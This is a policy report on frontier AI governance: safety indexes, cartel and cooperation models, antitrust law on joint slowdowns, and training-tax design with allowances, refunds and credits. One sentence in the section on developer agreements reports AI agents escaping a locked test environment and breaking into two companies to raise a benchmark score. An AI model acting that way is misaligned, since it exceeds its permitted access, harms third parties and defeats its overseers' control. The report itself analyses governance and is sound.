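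The safety scores show no such drop. Six of the seven companies graded in both summers improved slightly, while xAI's score fell by almost half. But compared with the winter 2025 edition, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose.

### Why a high score doesn't mean low risk

Both indexes depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims. It also can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information. Answering the institute's survey counts toward a company's score. A secretive developer with excellent security could therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes long reports.

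The scores also don't adjust for how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic ranks first for safety, but its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. A company that fails on safety but has much weaker models might pose less danger. IBM's 95 for transparency is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because many of the 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, energy use and business customers.

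A tax could therefore raise the average safety score without making AI safer. If a flat fee drove out xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average would rise from 1.27 to 1.67 even if the other six developers changed nothing.

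## Do fewer developers find it easier to agree on safety?

Fewer developers would probably find it easier to agree on safety, as long as they could catch a breach before the violator benefited from it. If one company could win the race permanently by breaking the agreement, no later punishment would deter it, even if it had only one rival. A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal in the United States and the EU. A government rule avoids both problems within its own country, and it works with many developers as well as with few.

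### Why small groups agree more easily

A small group has fewer members to persuade. If each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting the same terms, the chance that all of them accept is 51 percent with three developers and 26 percent with six. Each developer in a small group also has fewer rivals to monitor for cheating.

A developer also gains more from slowing down when it has fewer competitors. Suppose one developer could slow down at a cost of $2 billion and reduce the whole industry's expected accident losses by $9 billion. If there were three equal developers, its share of that saving would be $3 billion, so it would slow down even without an agreement. If there were six, its share would be only $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of slowing down, so it would not do so on its own.

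An agreement also has to survive temptation. Economists have a standard way to test this, which they mostly use to judge how easily companies can fix prices. Suppose n equal companies share a profit of V each year while they cooperate. A company that cheats takes all of V for one year, but the agreement then collapses and it earns nothing more. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the future, meaning what a dollar next year is worth to it today. Cooperating forever is worth

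V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = V/(n(1 − δ)),

while cheating is worth V. Cooperation is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight has to be at least 0.5 with two companies, 0.67 with three and 0.83 with six.

At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar of next year's profit is worth about 91 cents today, so even six companies could keep their agreement if they noticed cheating within a year. But if the companies see a 30 percent chance that some new technology will wipe out their market by then, that dollar is worth only about 64 cents today. Two companies could then keep the agreement but three could not, so a tax that drove out one of three developers could make cooperation possible.

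### When one breach wins the race

A cheater fears punishment only if it still has something to lose afterward. Suppose a developer that secretly speeds up has a probability p of building an AI so capable that it keeps the whole market for good. Its rivals can punish it only if this fails. Cheating is then worth V now plus a chance p of V in every later year, and the condition becomes

δ(1 − p) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

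| Developers | Weight on the future needed if cheating can't win for good | Highest chance of winning for good that the agreement survives, if the weight is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 7% |

Having fewer developers still makes agreement easier when the chance of winning for good is modest, but if that chance, p, is 1, the left side of the condition is zero and the agreement fails with any number of developers.

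Fear of disaster could deter a cheater instead. Suppose keeping the agreement is safe, while cheating always wins the race but may cause a catastrophe that destroys everything the winner would earn. A company that cares only about its earnings then cheats unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 50 percent with two developers and 67 percent with three. A company that also cares about everyone else would be deterred by a much lower risk, but its rivals can't be sure that it cares.

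Inspection helps more than punishment here, because an inspector who notices a secret training run in its first month can raise the alarm before the run produces anything. In September, Amodei called embedded outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR has started this work at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). But rivals have to trust the inspector, and David Sacks has already questioned METR's independence.

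### What developers have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, lets developers work together on safety research and share some information about threats. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members.

Talk of a slowdown became more serious in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused model training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

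A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, the letter had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said in a supportive statement that it expected a need to slow down "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

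On September 12, Amodei proposed slowing down now, in three steps. First, each company would have embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others depend on rivals and governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators within a day, according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

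The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its six signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the White House gave the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

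| Step | Who takes part | What it commits them to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies | Cooperation on research and some sharing of information | Any limit on what members build |
| Employees' letter | 1,324 employees by early August | Nothing, since it is a request to the government | Their employers, and any date for slowing down |
| September call for a slowdown | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and general support from the others | An agreed pace, a start date and penalties |
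| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Safety teams, controls, audits and board oversight | A limit on speed, and legal penalties |

The Accord lacks the common limit on pace that reduced the danger in Gan's model, because a company could meet every deadline and still train its next AI system as fast as before. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

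So far, companies have made firm promises only about measures that don't make them fall behind competitors. Earlier, in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a larger sacrifice, a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused.

### When a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output this way too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that they could do the same with a joint pause by AI developers, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release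 products.

The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers stop work on similar models.

If each developer decides alone whether to stop, they have made no agreement and face little legal risk, but none can be sure that its rivals will stop. A contract among all of them makes the pause more likely to hold, but also increases the chance that it is illegal. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend legally, although one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. Notification, inspection and penalties make an agreement hold, but they also help prove in court that it exists.

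Safety may not be a good defense against an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company could still face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value for a year, they would lose $240 million in total, and the damages would be $720 million.

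The first such lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX in California on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation. The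 companies could answer that each leader only endorsed an idea, and that no one agreed on a pace.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development." In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

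But the same article exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The Commission once used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to defend because it would delay better products. Its supporters would have to show that consumers gained more from the added safety than they lost from the delay.

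### Proposed exemptions

In the United States, most proposals would make it safer for developers to talk about safety or test one another's models. Fewer would let them slow down together. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes several options:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research, and it can limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger.
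- **Threat information.** A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress could extend this to other dangers from AI, although it would not cover a pause.
- **Guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into replacing it, and CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked them to protect safety work.
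- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, but Just Security warns that an answer often takes months.

New guidelines or a favorable review would also leave some risk, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, because a company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone.

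### Would a joint slowdown form a cartel?

David Sacks made the best-known objection to a waiver in a post on X in September. Constantin (2026) quotes it in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, published the day after Amodei's essay. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." He wanted product liability to discipline them instead. He also told them to agree not to build superintelligence, but under Felstead's reading, antitrust law may prohibit a binding agreement of that kind.

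Critics of the large technology companies share this suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to giving so much power to the head of the company that is winning.

In the earlier version of Sutton's model, a slowdown could be profitable even if nobody cared about safety. If all three developers halve their spending on quality, from $7.4 billion each to $3.7 billion, none loses customers to the others, and each one's profit doubles to $7.4 billion. Buyers pay as much as before for models about 16 percent worse.

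A slowdown would save the developers money whether or not they agreed to it for safety, so the savings don't prove that they are insincere. But outsiders would have to judge the agreement by its terms, not by whether the developers want it. A slowdown that ends when models pass published tests has a safety purpose, while an agreement on prices or customers does not.

The higher profit would also attract newcomers. As with a legal limit on capability, lower spending would make room for five developers instead of three, and a newcomer outside the agreement could outspend the members and overtake them. A cartel would therefore need a way to keep others out, such as a flat fee on developers. Concentrating the market to help companies agree on safety would also help them agree on prices.

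### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the three leaders would leave out about ten followers, seven of them Chinese. If all thirteen developers were equal and had to agree, each would have to place a weight of at least 0.92 on the future.

If the leaders halve their pace while a follower six months behind continues at full speed, the follower catches up in a year. If the slowdown also cuts the follower's pace by a quarter, catching up takes two years. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a US slowdown to slow Chinese developers somewhat, because American companies would have less capable models to distill and fewer advances to steal. This effect would be weaker for a follower that does most of its own research.

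For this reason, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wants such a pause to include developers in several countries.

Open-weight models are harder to include in a safety agreement. A developer can promise to stop releasing them, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and inspectors can't watch everyone who trains those copies further. The leading companies don't fully agree on open weights. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign an open letter supporting them, although the company says it has never called for a ban on them.

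Using a tax to reduce the number of developers would do little to solve this problem. Of the ten followers, only Meta and SpaceX are American. An American flat fee on training might drive out some smaller domestic companies but leave the foreign ones, so the group that had to agree would shrink less than the American market.

### A rule that binds every domestic developer

A government doesn't need every company's consent, and it can punish a company that breaks the rules without waiting for the others to retaliate. It can also stop a training run in progress. The nuclear industry's mutual inspection system likewise worked better when a regulator backed it.

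Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project tentatively propose four ways the US government could slow American AI developers. They recommend starting with the simplest, then using either the second or the third.

| Option | How it would work | Likely effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No company may improve its frontier models, including those it keeps in-house | Protects the leaders from being overtaken by any company under the rule |
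| Minimum shares of computing | For example, 70 percent serves outside users and 25 percent goes to safety work that the company publishes | Very hard for a developer without customers |
| Delay before using new models for research | AI research may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Mainly slows the leaders |
| Maximum risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a limit | Depends on the cost of an assessment |

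The second option would leave a company 5 percent of its computing for everything else, or about $0.5 billion a quarter at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions, and wouldn't have to decide whether a project counted as safety research. The publication requirement would discourage the company from using the safety share to gain a lead.

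But a start-up training its first model has no customers to serve, so it couldn't meet a 70 percent minimum. Neither could Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing before building superintelligence. The rule would need an exemption for small developers, or it could keep out more newcomers than a tax would.

The third option would keep companies from immediately using each new model to build the next. Lorica points out that it is hard to decide whether rules against AI improving itself cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to fix part of the training software. Auditors would need a clear answer to enforce a nine-month delay.

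Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if the government did it well, because a company could move faster by making its models safer. Their example limit of 1 percent existential risk per month amounts to about 11 percent over a year, so the limit would have to be much lower to make a long race safe. They concede that estimates of risk are subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

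A tax on training also applies to every domestic developer without requiring them to agree with each other, but it lets each one train as fast as it can pay to. A developer that expects a faster run to give it a permanent lead might pay almost any tax that its rivals could survive. A limit on pace would restrain that developer however much it was willing to pay, provided inspectors could see what it was doing.

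If a rule is binding, the number of developers matters mostly because it affects the cost of inspection, and the government could pay for more inspectors instead of driving companies out. A few companies would also find it easier than many to lobby together for a weaker rule.

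## Can a tax be designed to leave room for newcomers?

A government can leave room for newcomers by exempting small training runs, charging the leaders more, or returning part of the revenue to developers. All three can weaken the tax's effect on safety, because a model from a small training run can still be dangerous and a generous refund can attract more developers. Spending the revenue on safety research avoids this problem but does little to help a newcomer reach the frontier.

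### Taxing the whole run or only the excess

Suppose a government taxes training at 30 percent but wants to spare runs that cost up to $100 million. It could exempt those runs and tax the full cost of any larger one. Or it could give every developer a tax-free allowance of $100 million and tax only the spending above it.

| Cost of training run | Tax if the full cost counts above $100 million | Tax on the excess only |
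|---|---|---|
| $90 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $110 million | $33 million | $3 million |
| $500 million | $150 million | $120 million |
| $1.5 billion | $450 million | $420 million |

If the tax applies to a run's full cost, a company that expands its run from $90 million to $110 million pays $20 million for the extra training and $33 million in tax. A company with $130 million to spend can't afford a run above $100 million, so many companies would stop just below the threshold. Others would split their runs. The tax on a $180 million run is $54 million, but two $90 million runs are untaxed, so a company could train half of a model itself and have an affiliate finish it.

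With an allowance, the tax no longer jumps at the threshold, but splitting a company or a training run can still reduce the tax owed, because each extra allowance saves up to $30 million. To prevent this, the government would have to give each corporate group only one allowance and count all stages of a model's training together.

An allowance can also make room for another frontier developer, because it cuts every large developer's tax bill by the same amount. In the version of Sutton's model with a $100 billion market, a 100 percent training tax left three developers. If each could spend $800 million tax-free, the same equations give four developers. Their AI models would be only about 1 percent worse, but total training spending would rise from $11.1 billion to $14.1 billion, and one more company could have an accident.

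The Netherlands taxes industrial carbon emissions in this way. According to NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026), about 250 companies emitted roughly 41.1 million tonnes in 2025 and received allowances for 39.4 million, which together left them short by only about 4 percent of their emissions. A company that exceeds its allowance still saves the full rate, effectively €21.14, for each tonne it cuts. Complaints about competitiveness continued despite the generous allowance, and the government plans to scrap the levy.

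Graduated rates, which rise with the size of the training run, favor small developers more strongly, but they work badly if the government misjudges which sizes are dangerous. Sammet and Wale raise this problem in a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They would tax each training run by its amount of data and number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

Suppose the fee is $1 trillion for a model large enough to match human abilities, and then someone discovers how to match them with a model half that size. If the fee is proportional to size, it falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. If it rises very steeply with size, it might fall to $1 million. A proportional fee also gives companies no reason to train a model in small steps, because the fees for the steps add up to the same total.

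### Thresholds in existing AI laws

AI laws already use thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares several. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ computing operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million. These thresholds work like a tax on the whole training run, since a developer that barely crosses one takes on all of its duties.

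California's SB 53 softens the jump in obligations by using two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on it. Only a company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a company to stay under the revenue threshold by splitting up (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the operations threshold.

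Legislators added the revenue threshold to protect start-ups. The threshold was $100 million in July, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis.

But a company can be rich without having much revenue. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence could train a frontier model with investors' money and still have only the lighter duties. Spending is therefore a better test than revenue for a tax on the risk from training. New York's original RAISE Act would have been harder to avoid because its threshold was $100 million in total spending on computing for frontier models. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5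 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state later switched to California's revenue threshold.

### Why a fixed allowance becomes outdated

A fixed allowance exempts increasingly dangerous models as training methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $100 million in about 27 months, and a $100 million allowance will exempt it completely. The allowance also becomes less useful to a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier. If frontier training costs keep rising 3.5 times a year, the allowance will cover less than 1 percent of the cost of a frontier run in 27 months, down from a tenth of a $1 billion run today.

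A threshold in computing operations has the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that uses a sixteenth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold two years after the leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a threshold that rises over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems.

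The government could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that about seven models a year would use at least a third as much computing as the largest model, and about 15 would use at least a tenth. The forecast numbers stay roughly stable through 2028 but have wide error margins.

A relative threshold is harder for companies to plan for, because a developer may not know how much computing power its rivals use. The government could solve this by announcing a threshold each January, based on the largest training run reported the year before. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must take into account whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them.

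### The danger of exempting small developers

The main objection to these exemptions is that they spare small developers the cost of the tax even when their models are dangerous. If a model that cost $90 million to train can help someone build a biological weapon, the low training cost doesn't make the weapon less deadly. A small developer may also have less to spend on security than a large company, making it easier to steal from.

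California's legislators wrote SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier," but they also found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

A government could exempt a small developer from the tax and still require it to test its models for dangerous capabilities, although testing has fixed costs too. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to fund oversight, and some of that money could pay for newcomers' tests. If testing cost each company $10 million a year, ten newcomers would need $100 million a year. A 1 percent tax on Anthropic's computing costs, at their third-quarter rate, would raise about $400 million a year.

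### Should the leader pay more than a follower?

A comment on Sammet and Wale's proposal gives a reason to tax followers less even if their models are as capable as the leader's were. The commenter argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds a lot of existential risk, while a company that later trains an equal or weaker model adds less. Once GPT-5 exists, for example, charging someone $1 billion to train another model like the original ChatGPT might not make anyone safer. Carbon emissions are different, because 1,000 drivers do about 1,000 times as much harm as one, so each should pay the same rate.

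The commenter therefore suggests taxing any model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the best existing one, in proportion to how far it exceeds that threshold. The same idea works with training costs. If the largest run so far cost $1 billion, a 30 percent tax on spending above 30 percent of that record would start at $300 million.

| Developer | Training cost | Tax-free amount | Tax |
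|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that sets a new record | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $360 million (24%) |
| Follower, after the new record | $500 million | $450 million | $15 million (3%) |

If training costs halve every eight months, the follower could match the old $1 billion model eight months later and pay only $15 million in tax. Catching up would then cost less than pushing ahead. The surcharge on going first might also slow the leaders, because it would make a head start worth less, and in Gan's model developers race less when that happens. But if the surcharge were very large, each developer might wait for another to go first, or keep its largest training run secret.

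The argument is strongest for risks that come from advancing the frontier, such as losing control of an AI more capable than any built before, and weaker for theft and misuse. Suppose the first developer of a model that is good at breaking into computers lets only vetted security companies use it. If a follower gives away an equal model six months later, criminals get that capability for the first time, so the second model may do more harm than the first. This suggests taxing followers at a lower rate instead of exempting them, and charging them more for models they release without safeguards.

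The commenter also doubts that a tax is the best tool. Taxes work well when there are millions of polluters, but probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of winning the race to build artificial general intelligence. With so few companies, the commenter would prefer to require an international body's approval for any model above a threshold.

### Returning the revenue to developers

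Revenue recycling means returning a tax's revenue to the taxed industry or spending it on a related purpose. A refund can keep companies in business while the tax still discourages harmful activity.

The Cournot example shows how much the size of the refund matters. Five companies survive without a tax, and four survive with a per-unit tax of 2. Suppose the government returns half the revenue in equal shares, and each company takes its refund as given. With five companies, each earns 2.8 after the tax and gets 1.7 back, for a total of 4.5, which more than covers its fixed cost of 4. With six, each would have only about 3.5, so a sixth company stays out.

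| | No tax | Tax, no refund | Half refunded | All refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Total output | 10 | 8 | 8.3 | 8.75 |
| Revenue the government keeps | 0 | 16 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Combined gains before counting harm | 50 | 48 | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| Chance of at least one disaster a year, at 1% per developer | 4.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 6.8% |

Refunding half the tax revenue keeps all five companies in the market and still cuts output by 17 percent, compared with 20 percent without a refund. If the harm comes from use, this is nearly as safe as the tax without a refund. But if the harm comes from the number of developers, the half refund cancels the benefit of the tax, and a full refund makes disaster more likely than with no tax.

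A full refund draws in more companies because each one gets a payment just for being in the market. It also wastes money, since seven companies each pay the fixed cost. *Refunding Emissions Taxes* (Bontems, 2018) describes the economist Susumu Cato's proposal to combine refunds with an entry tax or license to prevent too much entry. In the example, an entry fee of 1 per company would bring the number back to five, as long as the government didn't refund the fee.

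Equal shares also give people a reason to set up companies just to collect refunds. Refunds proportional to sales would avoid that, but they would cancel a token tax, because a developer would pay 2 for each unit it sold and get 2 back. The refund has to depend on something other than what the government taxes.

### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

Since 1992, Sweden has charged power stations and factories for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides their boilers emit. The government returns almost all the money to them in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so a plant gains money if it emits less than average per unit of energy.

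In 2024, the charge was 50 kronor per kilogram emitted and the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour produced. A plant that produced 100 gigawatt-hours and emitted 10 tonnes that year would have paid 500,000 kronor and received 861,000, for a net gain of 361,000. If it had emitted 30 tonnes, it would have lost 639,000.

The refund made a high charge politically easier and protected large plants from smaller competitors that didn't have to pay. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) explains that plants had to measure their emissions continuously, which was too expensive for small ones. The charge therefore applied at first only to plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. As measuring became cheaper, the government lowered the threshold to 40 in 1996 and 25 in 1997.

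Emissions per unit of energy fell by about 40 percent within three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. Total emissions from the plants that paid stayed about the same, because the charge came to cover more plants and energy output rose by 77 percent. The latest figures, from the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), show emissions per unit about 57 percent below their 1992 level, though they have fallen little since the 2010s. In 2024, 288 plants paid about 573 million kronor. Of their 415 boilers and other production units, 113 got back more than they paid and the other 302 got back less.

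The charge probably caused much of the improvement. Plants already had individual emission limits, but most went well below them after the charge began. Swedish industry has halved its nitrogen oxide emissions from combustion since 1990, while emissions from industrial processes, which the charge doesn't cover, have fallen by only about 18 percent. Process emissions may be harder to reduce, though, so the charge may not explain the whole difference.

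### Why Swedish-style refunds may not suit frontier AI

Refunds weaken a large company's incentive to reduce harm. The largest share of the energy that any Swedish owner has produced is 12 percent. An owner with that share gets back 12 percent of whatever it pays, so cutting a kilogram of emissions saves it 44 kronor instead of 50. An AI developer with a third of the market would get back a third of its own tax, so a $100 charge would give it the same incentive as a charge of about $67 with no refund. The government could raise the rate by half to make up for this, but that rate would be too high for small developers, which get back almost none of what they pay.

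Refunds can also discourage companies from sharing safety methods. Suppose three equal developers each owe $3 billion for the risk they create, and the government refunds all the revenue in proportion to sales. One of them finds a technique that halves its taxable risk.

| | Ordinary tax | Refunded tax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain if it keeps the technique secret | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
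| Developer's gain if all three use it | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

Under the refunded tax, a developer gains only by being safer than its rivals. If they all adopt its safety technique, everyone's taxes and refunds fall equally, so the developer has a reason not to share it. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner identify this problem for regulated companies in general. It matters most for small practical improvements that a company can't patent, which in Sweden cut emissions substantially at little or no cost. An independent safety company receives no refund, so it would still want to sell its methods to everyone.

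Sweden's plants also all produce energy, which is easy to measure and compare. A token from a small chatbot and one from a powerful coding agent are much less alike. A refund for each token would favor developers that sell a lot of cheap text, and a refund based on revenue would favor those that charge high prices.

### Spending the revenue on safety research

Spending the revenue on safety research doesn't attract extra developers the way a full refund does. In the Cournot example, four companies would remain. If the research is public, newcomers can use it without repeating the work, and nobody loses a refund by sharing a discovery.

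Research spending can't replace a tax that is high enough to change behavior. France began charging for air pollution in 1990 and used the revenue to subsidize cleaner equipment and research. It set its rate for nitrogen oxides at only about 1 percent of Sweden's, partly to protect competitiveness, and didn't require continuous measurement of emissions. Researchers found that the charge had no measurable effect on emissions.

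### Tax credits for safety work

A tax credit rewards companies for doing safety research themselves. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, SMU Law Review, 2026) argues that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making their systems powerful as on making them safe. It proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think this is more realistic in the United States than strict rules, because credits can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

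*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the research credit to the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the Act's credit changed how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar push, and cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

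The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the more specific proposal of a 25 percent credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). A company would qualify only if it spent more on safety research than the year before and published its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Publication would help newcomers, but requiring higher spending each year could create another sudden jump. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, a company that raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million gets $30 million, but it gets nothing the next year if it spends $119 million.

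A credit's value to newcomers depends largely on which tax it reduces. A credit against income tax gives no immediate benefit to an unprofitable company unless the government pays it out in cash. Google could use it immediately, but most start-ups could not. A credit against a training tax would be more useful to an unprofitable newcomer, but only if the company did enough training to owe that tax.

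Safety work is also hard to distinguish from other research. Better reasoning, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and governance as well as alignment. Arbel replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so they would gain little by secretly spending a modest safety subsidy on them. But a company could also claim the credit for work it was already doing. At 25 percent, relabeling $400 million of existing research would bring in $100 million without any new safety work.

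Arbel also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10 percent of what they pay for tokens from an AI that has passed a safety certification. The credit could influence foreign developers that want American customers. But if certification cost every developer the same, the credit would favor large ones, much as a tax waiver for certified companies would. Public funding for newcomers' certification would reduce this advantage.

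### Public computing for researchers and newcomers

A government could also use the revenue to provide computing that researchers and small companies can't afford. SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the group's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

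Public computing would help outside researchers scrutinize AI more than it would help start-ups compete with leading developers. A 20 percent tax on a training run like Grok 4's would raise $98 million, enough to rent about 5,600 H100 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. Researchers could use these to test open-weight models or study safety methods. But a start-up would need all of them for five years to match Grok 4's training run, and by then the leading models would be far ahead.

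Much larger subsidies could help a newcomer catch up, but they might make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often helps, while subsidizing one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. A government would have to judge how careful each newcomer was before giving it computing power. It could avoid that judgment by reserving the computing power for researchers who test AI models but don't compete to build them.
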